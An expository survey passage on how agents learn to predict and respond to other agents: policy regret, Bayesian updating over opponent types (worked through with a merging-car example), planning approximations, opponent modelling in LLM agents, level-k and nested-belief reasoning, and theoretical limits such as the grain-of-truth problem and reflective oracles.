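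In a stochastic game, a policy specifies actions for many states, and an opponent might respond differently to every policy. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, show that learning can then be impractical even if the opponent has a short memory. With two actions, ten states and five steps per game, there are 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, policies that assign one action to each state and step. If the opponent's responses to different policies can be unrelated, the learner can't use the response to one policy to predict the response to another, and may have to try nearly all of them.

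They therefore assume that the opponent is "consistent", meaning that if two of the learner's policies agree on what to do in some state at some step, the opponent responds to both in the same way there. The learner in this example then has only 5 × 10 × 2 = 100 responses to learn when the opponent reacts only to the learner's current policy, and it can achieve policy regret of order √T.

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) extends this to games in which the learner cannot see the state directly. It allows the opponent to react to the learner's last m policies, but assumes that the opponent responds similarly to similar policies and that a few steps of observation reveal enough about the hidden state.

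The algorithm keeps every model of the game and the opponent that fits the data nearly as well as the best one. It picks the policy that would do best if the most favourable of these models were true. It plays that policy for m − 1 games before it starts recording data, so that the opponent's response can settle. The maximum length of each trial of a policy is double that of the last, but the algorithm ends a trial early if the results contradict the model it relied on. Without that check, one over-optimistic choice could last for a fixed share of all the games. Unlike the batch method, this algorithm models the opponent explicitly, so it can forecast what would happen under each policy.

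Arora proves that its algorithm's policy regret grows roughly as √T and that no algorithm can achieve a slower rate. This rate is better than the T^(2/3) in the table because Arora's opponent always responds by the same rule, whereas the losses in Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues' proof can drift. The hard case in Arora's proof is an opponent who never changes its behaviour, so the remaining regret comes from the ordinary difficulty of telling the best policy from others that are almost as good.

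The method also works if the opponent's memory fades instead of stopping after m games. If the opponent keeps a running average of the learner's policies, with a weight of 0.1 on the newest, a learner playing a million games should wait 145 games after each change of policy before it collects data. But these results cover only how much data a learner needs. Computing the best policy in such games is intractable in general, even when the learner already knows the rules and the opponent.

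### When external regret is enough

If the opponent does not respond, bₜ(a) equals bₜ and the two kinds of regret are equal. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues give the example of an investor who puts a small sum into one stock at a time. These trades are too small to move prices, so yesterday's prices show what any other choice would have earned.

The investor could choose each stock with a probability proportional to exp(ηM), where M is what the stock would have earned so far and η controls how strongly past results count. With a suitable η, the average result over T rounds comes within roughly 1/√T of the best single stock, even if prices follow no pattern. The investor does not need to forecast prices but still relies on one prediction about others, that the market will not respond to the investor's trades. If the sum invested grows large enough to move prices, that prediction fails, and recorded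 prices no longer show what the investor would have earned by holding a single stock.

De Farias and Megiddo note that learners with low external regret earn at least the maximin value in the long run, even against opponents who respond. This value is the most a player can guarantee whatever the opponent does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, it is 0.2 per round, and the learner earns only this minimum when it defects against tit-for-tat.

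Opponents who respond slowly are an intermediate case. A learning algorithm is "stable" if a few recent moves by the other player hardly change its behaviour, and most common algorithms are stable. In 2018 Arora and colleagues proved that if two players both use stable algorithms with low external regret, both also have low policy regret when the alternative changes only their last m moves. Two such learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma still end up defecting and earn 0.2 each, instead of the 0.6 each would earn if both cooperated, because a few cooperative moves by either would barely change what the other does.

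## Acting on beliefs about which kind of agent one faces

An agent can need thousands of rounds to learn by trial how an opponent responds, but a merging car has only a few seconds with each driver. The car can decide faster if it already knows what kinds of driver use the road, because it only has to work out which kind it has met.

The economist John Harsanyi formalized this idea in 1967 and 1968. In his games, chance gives each player one of several types, and each player knows only its own. For an agent dealing with strangers, a type is a policy it thinks an opponent may be following. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, treat a type as a "blackbox" program that takes in the history of the interaction and returns a probability for each action. The program may learn during the interaction, or keep reacting to something the agent did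 long ago.

Harsanyi assumed that the players know how common each type is, which was controversial at the time. Albrecht and colleagues drop this assumption. Their agent works from its own list of types and its own starting belief, and either may be wrong.

### Updating a belief about a driver

Suppose 90% of drivers are courteous and yield to a merging car with probability 0.99, while 10% are aggressive and yield with probability 0.20. A car that knows nothing else about a driver calculates

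p = 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.911.

Merging has an expected loss of 8.9, so the car waits.

The other driver then slows a little. Courteous drivers do this 80% of the time and aggressive drivers 10% of the time. Under Bayes' rule, the car multiplies its belief in each type by the probability that a driver of that type would have slowed:

courteous: 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

aggressive: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

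Dividing both by their total, 0.73, makes them add up to 1 again. The car's probability that the driver is courteous is now 0.986. The expected loss from merging falls to 2.1, so merging is the better choice. If the driver had not slowed, that probability would have fallen to two thirds and the expected loss would have risen to 27.3.

Slowing is a useful signal only because the two types of driver behave so differently. If aggressive drivers slowed half the time, perhaps because of traffic ahead, merging after the driver slowed would still have an expected loss of 6.1, and the car should wait.

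A car that caps the probability of a collision at 1% must wait, because the risk is still 2.1%. More evidence about the driver would reduce the car's uncertainty about the driver's type but would not change this decision, because even a courteous driver fails to yield 1% of the time. If q is the probability the car assigns to the driver being aggressive, the probability of a collision is 0.01 + 0.79q, which is above 1% unless q is exactly zero.

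Albrecht and colleagues prove that, with this kind of updating, the agent's probabilities for how play will continue eventually come arbitrarily close to the true ones. The proof assumes that the opponent keeps the same type, that this type is on the agent's list, and that the agent initially gives every type on the list a nonzero probability. It extends a 1993 result by the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer to games with many states.

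Multiplying each type's probabilities over the rounds can fail when the opponent changes type. Suppose one type always plays A, another always plays B, and the opponent switches between them at random. Once the opponent has played both actions, the agent's belief in each type is zero, so it cannot use either type to plan. The agent could add the probabilities instead, but then it may never become certain of the type of an opponent that does not change. If the opponent always plays A, and the agent's types are "always A" and "A half the time", each round adds 1 to the true type's score and 0.5 to the other's. The belief in the true type stays at two thirds however long they play.

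The starting belief can matter long after the agent has identified its opponent. Albrecht and colleagues tested this in 78 games with two actions per player, giving the agent ten possible opponent types, including the true one. The agent often found the true type within three to five rounds, and in most cases within 20. Different starting beliefs still led to different long-run payoffs, because the agent's first few actions changed how the opponent adapted to it. Starting with a strong belief in the types that would be best for the agent to face consistently produced higher payoffs than treating all types as equally likely. In traffic, the same optimism would mean expecting other drivers to yield, which could cause a collision the first time one didn't.

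### Planning when the type is hidden

A belief gives the car the probability of each outcome now, but a good plan must also allow for what the car will learn later. Zhu and Lin describe this problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, a Markov decision process in which the agent sees only part of what matters. Here it sees the state of the environment but not the opponent's type. The current state s and the current belief μ contain everything useful in the history.

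Let V(s, μ) be the lowest expected total cost from that point on, C(s, a, b) the immediate cost, and π_θ the policy of type θ. Leaving out the lower weight that Zhu and Lin give to later rewards, the exact solution satisfies

V(s, μ) = minₐ Σ μ(θ) × π_θ(b | s) × [C(s, a, b) + Σ T(s′ | s, a, b) × V(s′, μ′)].

The outer sum runs over every type θ and every combination b of the opponents' actions, and the inner sum over every next state s′. After seeing b, the agent updates its belief to μ′. Beliefs can take infinitely many values, so a computer can solve the equation exactly only for very small problems.

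One approximation holds the belief fixed, replacing μ′ with μ. Another works out the best plan against each type as if the agent knew the type, then averages the costs:

choose the action a with the lowest Σ μ(θ) × Q_θ(s, a),

where Q_θ(s, a) is the expected total cost of taking action a and then playing as well as possible against type θ. Engineers call this approximation QMDP.

To see how these differ, give the merging car two more options. It can indicate first, which costs 1 in lost time and prompts the driver to slow or not at the rates given above. Or it can hesitate for a moment, which costs 0.5 and reveals nothing. After either, it chooses again. The three methods assign these expected losses:

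| Choice | Exact solution | Belief held fixed | Best plans averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge now | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| Wait | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Indicate, then choose | 3.9 | 6.0 | 2.4 |
| Hesitate, then choose | 4.4 | 5.5 | 1.9 |

The exact planner indicates, which adds a loss of 1. With probability 0.73 the driver slows and the car merges, at an expected loss of 2.08. If the driver doesn't slow, the car waits, for a loss of 5. The total expected loss is 1 + 0.73 × 2.08 + 0.27 × 5, or about 3.9.

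A planner that holds its belief fixed ignores what it could learn by indicating, so it counts only the delay and waits. It also treats the driver's type as if it were redrawn at random at every step. Suppose the car has to merge in front of the same driver three times. Under the fixed belief, the probability that the driver yields every time is 0.911³, or 0.76. The true probability is 0.87, because a courteous driver stays courteous. Updating the belief and replanning after each observation reduces these errors, but the planner still never chooses an action for what it would reveal about the driver.

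The planner that averages the best plans makes the opposite mistake. It assumes that it will know the type after its next action, whatever that action is, so it chooses the delay with the smallest loss, which is to hesitate. Hesitating teaches it nothing, so it faces the same choice again and hesitates again, losing 0.5 each time. It also needs a separate plan for every combination of types. One map in Zhu and Lin's route-planning experiment has three opponents with 85 types each, which makes 614,125 combinations.

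Zhu and Lin combine the methods by updating the belief for the first few steps of the plan, holding it fixed for the steps after that, and estimating the rest with a rule of thumb. In the example, updating for one step is enough to show that indicating is worthwhile. But they assume that every type chooses actions from the current state alone, without learning or reacting to the past, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption.

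A simpler method is to plan only for the most likely type. Albrecht and Stone note that an agent can keep a ready-made strategy for each class of opponent and use the one that fits. In *ReCollab* (2025), a language model classifies a teammate's type using a behaviour rubric, and the agent then plays the best response to that type. This requires much less planning but ignores the agent's uncertainty about its classification. Before the other driver slows, "courteous" is by far the most likely type, so a car using this method would merge and lose 8.9 on average.

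### Acting to learn

Seeing whether the driver slows reduces the car's expected loss from 5 to 2.87, before counting any loss from indicating. Indicating is therefore worthwhile if it adds less than 2.13 to the expected loss. Albrecht and colleagues point out that an agent that updates its beliefs within its plan needs no separate rule for exploring, because it already accounts for what each action could reveal. This works only if the true type is among those the agent considers and it plans far enough ahead.

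Some differences between types show only after a risky action. In an example from Albrecht and colleagues, an opponent of either type cooperates as long as the agent does. If the agent defects, one type has a 10% chance of starting to defect forever, and the other has a 50% chance. An agent that always cooperates predicts its opponent perfectly but never learns which type it has met. Defecting would provide some evidence, but it would also carry a 30% chance of ending cooperation for good if the two types are equally likely. Albrecht and Stone list safe exploration of this kind among the field's open problems.

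It is usually safer to create a situation in which the other agent's ordinary behaviour reveals what kind of agent it is. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) presents robots built to do this. They look for "critical decision points", where a person's next action would depend on their goal. To find these points, the robots compare the predicted actions for every pair of goals and add up the differences. If every goal leads to the same next action, the total is zero and watching the person reveals nothing about their goal.

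In one test, a robot and a simulated person took turns preparing one of 30 recipes, and only the person knew which. The robot looked four moves ahead and chose steps that were likely to be useful and to help reveal the recipe. It preferred steps that many recipes share, such as fetching a spoon. This left the person to take a more specific step, such as fetching sugar for a parfait rather than salt for oatmeal.

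A meal took 18.7 steps on average if nobody made a mistake. Ghose and colleagues' method added 0.70 steps to that. A method that inferred the goal without steering the person added 11.0, and a version that ignored earlier actions when judging which situations were revealing added 9.46. A robot that sought information as fast as possible added 7.02. It tended to commit to specific steps too early, and in a trial with a real robot it fetched an onion for a smoothie.

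The second test was a game of hide-and-seek in which the hider followed one of several secret routes and dodged whenever it saw the robot. The robot drove the hider towards a place where the routes separated, then moved out of sight to see which one the hider took. In 30 games with real robots, the robot caught the hider in 27 time steps on average. A robot that explored at random took 39 steps longer, and one that only tried to get close took 24 steps longer.

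In these experiments, either a program or one of the researchers played the person, so the results don't show how people react when a robot steers them. The robot also had a complete list of possible recipes or routes, and the person never changed goals. In a real kitchen, someone might be cooking a recipe that is not on the list.

### When the true type is missing

If an opponent's real policy is not among the types the agent considers possible, Bayes' rule can only shift belief among wrong types. More evidence may then make the agent more confident without making it more accurate.

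Suppose the merging car has watched one driver respond to 20 other cars and yield to 16 of them. The driver's true probability of yielding is 0.80, but the car considers only courteous drivers, who yield with probability 0.99, and aggressive drivers, who yield with probability 0.20. Each yield multiplies the odds that the driver is courteous by 0.99 / 0.20, or 4.95, and each failure to yield divides them by 0.80 / 0.01, or 80. After all 20 encounters, the odds have risen from 9 to 1 to about 28,500 to 1. The car therefore expects to lose 1 by merging, when the true expected loss is 20.

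Further observations would strengthen this error, because the courteous type fits a driver who yields 80% of the time better than the aggressive type does. The courteous type is the better fit for any driver who yields more than about 73% of the time. If the driver yields between 73% and 95% of the time, the car becomes almost certain that it should merge when it should wait.

An agent can sometimes succeed even if all its hypotheses about the other agent are wrong. Albrecht and colleagues describe an opponent who alternates between left and right, starting with left, and an agent who must match the opponent's move once. The agent's two hypotheses are that the opponent always plays right and that it repeats the sequence "left, right, right". Each is wrong about half the time, but the agent still completes the task. If its only hypothesis is that the opponent alternates starting with right,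 it chooses the wrong move every time and never completes the task.

Albrecht and colleagues call a list of types "critical" if it can trap the agent in this way, so that it endlessly repeats actions it wrongly expects to work when other actions would. They compare the agent with an ideal one that always knows the true types. If the list is not critical and the agent only takes actions that the ideal agent might also take, both have the same probability of completing the task. They are also equally likely to finish within any given time under a stricter condition, which requires that the states can be grouped so that both agents move from group to group with the same probabilities.

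These results help a designer who knows how the other agents behave and wants to check a list of types before using it. They are little help to a car on the road, because checking the conditions requires knowing the true types. They also cover only whether the agent completes its task, not damage along the way, unless the designer defines the task to exclude such damage.

One precaution is to include a type whose predictions change with the observations. Suppose the car adds a third type, whose probability of yielding it estimates from the driver's record so far, starting with one imaginary yield and one imaginary refusal. Even if the car initially gives this type a probability of just 1%, the 20 observations raise that to about 93%. The car then expects the driver to yield with probability 0.79, close to the true 0.80, and waits. But with only one or two observations, the extra type would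 make hardly any difference.

### Detecting that every type is wrong

An agent cannot tell from its belief whether its list of types is incomplete. As Albrecht and colleagues explain, the belief compares types with each other, so a belief close to 1 in one type means only that the other types fit worse. To find out whether a type is plausible at all, the agent has to compare that type's predictions with what the opponent did. *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht, 2019) treats this as a statistical hypothesis test that runs during the interaction.

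If the driver were the courteous type, who yields 99% of the time, the chance of four or more refusals in 20 would be about 1 in 23,000. The car should therefore reject that type, even though the odds favour it over the aggressive type by 28,500 to 1. The aggressive type fits even worse, so the car should conclude that neither type on its list is right.

Most interactions are harder to test, because the predicted probabilities change with every situation and the opponent's actions depend on what came before. Albrecht and colleagues deal with this as follows:

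1. After each round, the agent records the opponent's action. It also draws an artificial action at random from the probabilities that its hypothesis gave for that round.
2. It scores how well the real record and the artificial record fit the hypothesis, and averages the difference between the scores over time.
3. It draws many more artificial records in the same way, to learn how large that difference usually is when the hypothesis is true.
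4. If the real difference would be very unlikely under the hypothesis, the agent rejects it.

The agent can test a single type, or the mixture of types that its current belief implies. Albrecht and colleagues report that the test was accurate and took little computation in a wide range of experiments. They suggest that after a rejection the agent try a new set of types or fall back on a cautious default, such as the strategy with the best worst-case outcome.

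The test can prevent harm only if the evidence comes before the harm. A car that meets a driver once may see only a slight change of speed, which almost any type of driver might make. A driver who wants a collision could slow down first, as a courteous driver would, and the car would have no reason to reject the courteous type until the gap closed.

### When does opponent modelling help?

Petran and Edelkamp (2027), in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, tested when predicting an opponent is useful. In their game, two players compete to collect food on a small grid, and each sees only its surroundings. Petran and Edelkamp trained two versions of the same learning program. One version also had an opponent model, a neural network that estimates where the opponent is heading and marks the likely destinations on a map. During training, the network learned from where the opponent eventually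 went.

On a map with seven widely spaced pieces of food, two equally good players should get 3.5 each. The table shows how many more pieces the program collected with the opponent model than without it, using the more reliable training method. Players could see two squares away in thick fog and five in thin fog.

| Opponent | Thick fog | Thin fog |
|---|---|---|
| Food collector used in training | 0.64 | 0.41 |
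| Food collector new to the program | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Tracker that races for the food nearest the program | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The model helped against opponents that sought food, but hardly at all against the tracker. Petran and Edelkamp argue that this is because the tracker's target is the program itself, which already has information about its own position and destination. The result for the new food collector is less impressive than it looks, because the opponent model had been trained early on with that kind of player, though the rest of the program had not.

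On a second map, where food was plentiful and close together, the model added at most 0.23 pieces whenever the ordinary program had trained successfully. Losing one piece mattered little there because another was always nearby.

Petran and Edelkamp then blanked out the map of likely destinations after training. Against the familiar opponent in thick fog, the program's score fell from 3.33 to 2.23, about half a piece below the program that never had a model. So the program was relying on its forecasts, although some of the drop may have occurred because a blank map was unfamiliar to it. With a less reliable training method, part of the advantage often remained after the map was blanked, which suggests that the opponent model also made training more stable. They ran each setting only three times, and the results against the new food collector and the tracker in thick fog varied by at least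 as much as the average gain.

Language-model agents have also benefited from explicit opponent models. In *SOM* (2026), Cao, Xu and colleagues tested the 2024 model GPT-4o in a game where each player picks a number from 1 to 100 and the player closest to 80% of the average wins. After each round, the agent writes down possible reasons for an opponent's choice. It turns these explanations into a diagram that links what the opponent saw, what it may have believed and what it did. The agent keeps the links that recur most often and uses them, along with examples of its own correct predictions, to predict the opponent's next choice.

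The researchers added the parts one at a time, against opponents that reasoned step by step:

| Version | Prediction error | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 43.0% | 0.04 |
| With direct links from observations to choices | 30.4% | 0.19 |
| With intermediate beliefs | 27.1% | 0.51 |
| With rarely confirmed links removed | 26.9% | 0.54 |
| With examples of correct predictions | 25.3% | 0.61 |

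Adding the intermediate beliefs lowered the forecast error by only 3.3 percentage points, but the win rate rose from 0.19 to 0.51. Small improvements in forecasting may matter a great deal when only the closest guess wins, or the extra reasoning may also have helped the agent choose its own number.

The starting point of 4% also makes the gain look larger than it is. Against the same opponents, GPT-4o won 16% of games when it reasoned step by step, and 54% with an existing method that works out what opponents think others will do. The 54% is within the margin of error of the full system's 61%. Cao and colleagues report a clearer difference across all the opponents they tried, with average win rates of 53% for their system and 45% for the existing method.

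A second game, in which players bid for water to stay alive, came closer to testing safety. A player who misjudged the others' bids could pay too much or get no water. Agents with the full opponent model survived 7.8 rounds on average, compared with 7.1 for the best alternative and 5.1 for the language model alone.

An opponent model can also help an agent that did not build it. Cao and colleagues gave LLaMA-3-8B, a much weaker model than GPT-4o, the diagram and examples that GPT-4o had collected, and had it play the number game against the same opponent. Its prediction error fell to 45.8%, from 76.1% when it reasoned step by step without them, and its win rate rose from 0.07 to 0.31.

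## Predicting an agent that is also predicting

While a merging car works out what kind of driver it is facing, that driver may be working out what kind of car is about to merge, so each prediction depends on the other. This raises an objection to the argument that safe action requires prediction, because the required prediction may be impossible to obtain when the other agent is predicting too.

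The problem is clearest in the game of matching pennies. Players A and B each show heads or tails at the same time. A wins 1 from B if the coins match, and B wins 1 from A if they differ. If A expects B to show tails, A should show tails. But if B foresees this, B will show heads, so A should show heads. If B foresees that too, B will show tails. The reasoning then repeats, and a player whose choice the other can predict loses every round.

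The cycle ends if both players choose by tossing a fair coin. Each then wins half the rounds on average, and neither can gain by changing only its own strategy. Game theorists call such a combination of strategies a Nash equilibrium, and this is the only one in matching pennies. Each player can correctly predict the other's probabilities, but not how the other's coin will land.

Programs can get stuck in a similar loop. If A's program is public and eventually stops, B can run it to see what A will do. But if A's program also runs B's, neither ever finishes, as Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues point out in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025).

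### Stopping after a few steps

One way to predict an agent that is also predicting is to assume that it reasons only a few steps ahead. In a level-k model, a level-0 player chooses without thinking about the others. A level-1 player chooses the best response to level 0, a level-2 player the best response to level 1, and so on. Suppose many people each pick a number from 1 to 100 and try to get closest to half the average. Random level-0 guesses average about 50, so a level-1 player picks 25 and a level-2 player about 13. In experiments, most people choose numbers near 25 or 13. A player who reasons without limit picks 1, which usually loses against such people.

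To apply this to the merge example, suppose the other driver loses 2 by yielding. Holding costs the driver 100 if the car merges and nothing if it waits. If a level-0 car merges with probability m, a level-1 driver expects to lose 100m by holding, and therefore yields if m is above 0.02. A level-2 car predicts the driver's choice and responds to it:

| How often a level-0 car merges | Driver's expected loss from holding | Level-1 driver | Level-2 car |
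|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | holds | waits |
| 1 time in 100 | 1 | holds | waits |
| 5 times in 100 | 5 | yields | merges |
| Half the time | 50 | yields | merges |

The level-2 car's decision depends entirely on how often an unthinking car would merge, and the car treats its forecast as certain. A cognitive hierarchy model removes this certainty by letting each player believe that the others are spread over all the lower levels. Suppose the car thinks one driver in five is level 0 and yields half the time, while the rest are level 1 and always yield. The probability that the other driver yields is then 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, so the car waits.

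In matching pennies, more steps of reasoning don't bring the players closer to an answer. If a level-0 A shows heads, a level-1 B shows tails, a level-2 A shows tails, a level-3 B shows heads and a level-4 A shows heads again. A level-4 A therefore loses to a level-1 B, because A expected a level-3 B. A player can lose as much by overestimating how far the other player reasons as by underestimating it.

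### Beliefs about beliefs

Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi took a more general approach in 2005, in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*. They extended the partially observable Markov decision process so that the hidden part of the situation includes what the other agent believes. In the resulting interactive POMDP, an agent i at level ℓ is uncertain about

(s, bⱼ, θⱼ),

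where s is the state of the environment, bⱼ is the belief that the other agent, j, holds at level ℓ − 1, and θⱼ describes j's goal, in the notation of *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (2023). At level 0 only s is left. Beliefs could in principle be nested without end, but Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi proposed a finite number of levels as an approximation that a computer can handle.

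Suppose a driver starts out thinking that a car on the slip road has a 1% chance of moving in now. Holding then has an expected loss of 1, so the driver holds. Cars that are about to merge indicate 90% of the time, and other cars 10% of the time. A driver who sees an indicator updates the chance of a merge to

0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 0.083.

Holding now has an expected loss of 8.3, so the driver yields. The merging car can follow the same calculation, but it doesn't know whether the driver has seen its indicator. If it puts the probability that the driver has seen it at 0.97, its expected loss from merging is 3, so it merges. If it puts the probability at 0.90, the expected loss is 10, so it waits.

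The driver in this example predicts what other cars will do from fixed frequencies, without modeling what their drivers think. Interactive POMDPs usually make the same assumption about their lowest-level agents. In *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013), for instance, a level-0 agent plans as if the other agent's actions were random noise. A level-0 player in a level-k model doesn't plan around anyone, so the driver would be at level 0 in an interactive POMDP but at level 1 in a level-k model.

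The regress returns if cars start to indicate just to make drivers yield. The 10% figure then rises, an indicator becomes weaker evidence, and drivers who notice stop yielding to it. Another level of nesting would capture this, but each level multiplies the computation. To update its belief, an agent must work out how the other agent updates and plans, which requires the same work one level further down. If each agent considers ten possible models of the other at every level, three levels involve 1,000 chains of models. *Interactive POMDP Lite* avoids this growth by predicting the other agent as if the environment were fully observable, so the work rises only in proportion to the number of levels.

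### A grain of truth

An agent might avoid choosing a level by starting with a broad belief and learning from play. Kalai and Lehrer's 1993 theorem gives a condition under which this works. Their players repeat a game forever, see every action, know their own payoffs and always choose the best response to their beliefs. Each player's initial belief must contain a "grain of truth", which means it gives some positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others are actually using. Everyone's forecasts then become as accurate as one likes, and play comes to resemble an approximate Nash equilibrium.

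A small probability is enough because wrong hypotheses lose weight whenever their forecasts are bad. Suppose the opponent's strategy involves no chance, and the agent initially gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. Each time the agent gives the opponent's actual move a probability of one half or less, the probability its initial beliefs gave to the whole record of moves falls by at least half. That probability can never drop below 1 in 1,000, so the agent can make at most nine forecasts this bad. The theorem doesn't limit when they happen or how much harm they do.

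The condition is much harder to meet when the opponent is learning too. The agent must give some probability to the opponent's strategy. That strategy is a best response to the opponent's beliefs about the agent, and those beliefs must in turn give some probability to the agent's own strategy. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example that meets the condition. Two players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma consider only the set of strategies that cooperate until some chosen round, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. Whatever probabilities a player gives to these strategies, the best response is also in the set. If the players also consider tit-for-tat possible, the best response is no longer in the set, and the guarantee no longer holds.

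### Why best responses escape the beliefs

Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that this difficulty is widespread. In his simplest example, two people play matching pennies, and each considers three strategies possible: always heads, always tails, and tossing a fair coin every round. Either player can learn to predict any of the three. But the sensible response is to watch the first round and then exploit what it suggests. A therefore copies B's first move in every later round, and B plays the opposite of A's first move, though neither player thought such a strategy possible.

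Suppose both show heads in the first round. From then on, A shows heads and B shows tails. After seeing both heads and tails from B, A becomes certain that B is tossing a coin. Heads is as good as tails against a coin, so A has no reason to change. A loses every round after the first but, under Bayes' rule, stays certain that B is tossing a coin.

Nachbar's theorem covers two-player repeated games in which neither player has a weakly dominant action, meaning one that is never worse than any alternative. Each player regards some set of strategies as conventional. If these sets are "neutral", no beliefs both allow the players to learn to predict all conventional strategies and give each player a conventional best response. Neutral sets don't depend on the payoffs, they treat the players and actions alike, and they don't shrink when a player gets more actions. They also include trivial variants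 of every strategy they contain, such as one that swaps heads and tails, and some deterministic version of any randomising strategy they contain. The result holds for sufficiently impatient players in general, and for players with any degree of patience in many games, including matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors.

The proof takes any deterministic strategy in A's set. Some strategy for B beats it in every round, and B's set includes that strategy because the sets are neutral. If A could learn to predict B's strategy, A would foresee the losses and switch, so A's original strategy was not a best response. Randomising doesn't help, because a random strategy is optimal only if each deterministic strategy it mixes is optimal too.

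Adding more complicated strategies to the set makes the best response even more complicated. A set of every possible strategy contains the best response, but prediction then fails. Nachbar points out that any forecasting rule has an opponent who always does what the rule considers less likely, like the opponent who hides a coin from a learner, so the rule is wrong by at least one half in every round.

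Nachbar claimed only that caution cannot rule out a failure to learn, not that failure is certain or even likely. He later generalised the theorem in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2003). In *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, Norman (2022) replies that players need to be able to learn only optimal play, not every strategy in the set. With that weaker requirement, rational players can learn an equilibrium in many games that Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games. This matters for traffic because two drivers usually both want to avoid a collision.

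### Why accurate forecasts can require a coincidence

*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), by Dean Foster and Peyton Young, reaches a stronger conclusion without restricting what the players believe. The underlying game has two players with opposed interests, as in matching pennies, and every equilibrium requires both to use all their actions at random. Before play begins, a small random amount drawn from a continuous range is added to every payoff. Each player learns only its own payoffs, so it is slightly uncertain about the other's. The players are perfectly rational, can have any degree of patience, and learn only from the actions they see.

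Foster and Young prove that, if the random amounts are small enough, then with probability one at least one player never learns to predict the other. A player learns to predict its opponent if it forecasts the probabilities of the opponent's next action with an average squared error that shrinks towards zero. Play also does not come close to a Nash equilibrium.

The argument is simplest for players who care only about the current round. If A is certain to show heads and B predicts this, B will show tails, but if A predicts that, A will not show heads. Both players can therefore forecast accurately only if at least one of them randomises. A perfectly rational player randomises only when its actions are exactly equally good. Suppose B gains 1.02 instead of 1 by showing tails against heads, with the other payoffs unchanged. B is then indifferent only if it forecasts heads with probability 2/4.02,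 or about 0.4975, and makes a definite choice at any other forecast.

B's forecast depends on its starting beliefs and the history of play. After ten rounds there are 4¹⁰ (about a million) possible histories, so B could be making at most that many forecasts. Each forecast makes B indifferent only if B's payoffs satisfy an exact equation, and payoffs drawn from a continuous range satisfy any given equation with probability zero. The same holds after any number of rounds.

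The proof is longer for patient players, because they might follow predictable patterns of reward and punishment. Foster and Young show that if both players forecast accurately, neither can expect to win much more than the other allows, so neither can make predictable choices that the other could exploit. Both must therefore randomise for many rounds in a row, which again requires a coincidence that has probability zero.

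The proof relies on perfectly rational players, who randomise only when they are exactly indifferent between actions. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a player who also randomises when two actions are nearly equal. It also concerns only what the players can forecast, and an onlooker may be able to say more about their average behaviour. Suppose each player in matching pennies responds to how often the other has shown heads so far. Over time, heads and tails come up in their equilibrium proportions, although neither player randomises and neither can forecast the other's next choice.

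### A device that answers questions about itself

Leike and colleagues looked for a large set of strategies that does contain its own best responses. They used a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions such as "does this program output 1 with probability greater than p?" The programs can consult the oracle too, so its answers must be consistent with the effects they have on those programs.

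Suppose a program queries an oracle about which of two outputs the program is more likely to produce, then produces the other. Any definite answer would be wrong. The oracle avoids this by answering at random, giving each answer half the time. The program then produces each output with probability one half, so neither is more likely and neither answer is false. This is the same solution as tossing a coin in matching pennies.

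The set contains every strategy that a program can follow with the oracle's help, including all ordinary computable strategies. An agent can hold a belief over the whole set, and its best response is also in the set. To choose between two actions, the agent queries the oracle about which is worth more. If their values are equal, the oracle's answer may be random, which is how rational agents randomise. Wyeth and colleagues explain that the set avoids the conflict Nachbar found because deterministic versions of these best responses may be missing from it.

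The result doesn't contradict Foster and Young's either. Wyeth and colleagues' theorem covers only payoffs that a program can compute. Foster and Young's game draws its payoffs at random from a continuous range, where almost no number is computable, so the payoffs the theorem covers have probability zero in that game.

In 2025 Wyeth and colleagues also concluded that the 2016 paper had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem, and they gave one for repeated games whose rules the players know. If all the players choose best responses to a suitable belief over the set, their play eventually resembles an approximate Nash equilibrium.

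If the agents don't know the game, best responses to such beliefs may not be enough to reach an equilibrium. Leike and colleagues describe two agents in matching pennies who each believe that departing from a routine may lead to zero reward forever. One repeats "heads, heads, tails" and wins two thirds of the rounds against the other, which always shows heads. The second agent could win more by showing tails at the right moments, but it considers this too dangerous to try. Agents do converge to an approximate equilibrium if they use Thompson sampling, which means picking one hypothesis at random according to their beliefs, acting for a while as if it were true, and then picking again.

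Thompson sampling succeeds by trying things that a cautious agent would avoid, which is an awkward basis for a safety guarantee. Under the theorem, a policy does well if it comes close to the best result still possible. After an irreversible crash, hardly anything better is possible, so whatever the wrecked car does can count as a near-perfect response. The equilibrium may also be a poor one, and convergence doesn't imply cooperation. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that always defecting is an equilibrium of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

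The agents must also share the same oracle, and no program can fully replace it. Given enough time, a program can approximate the oracle's answers to any desired accuracy, but it cannot determine when it has reached that accuracy, so the approximation is of little use to a car that has a few seconds to merge.

### Agents that predict themselves

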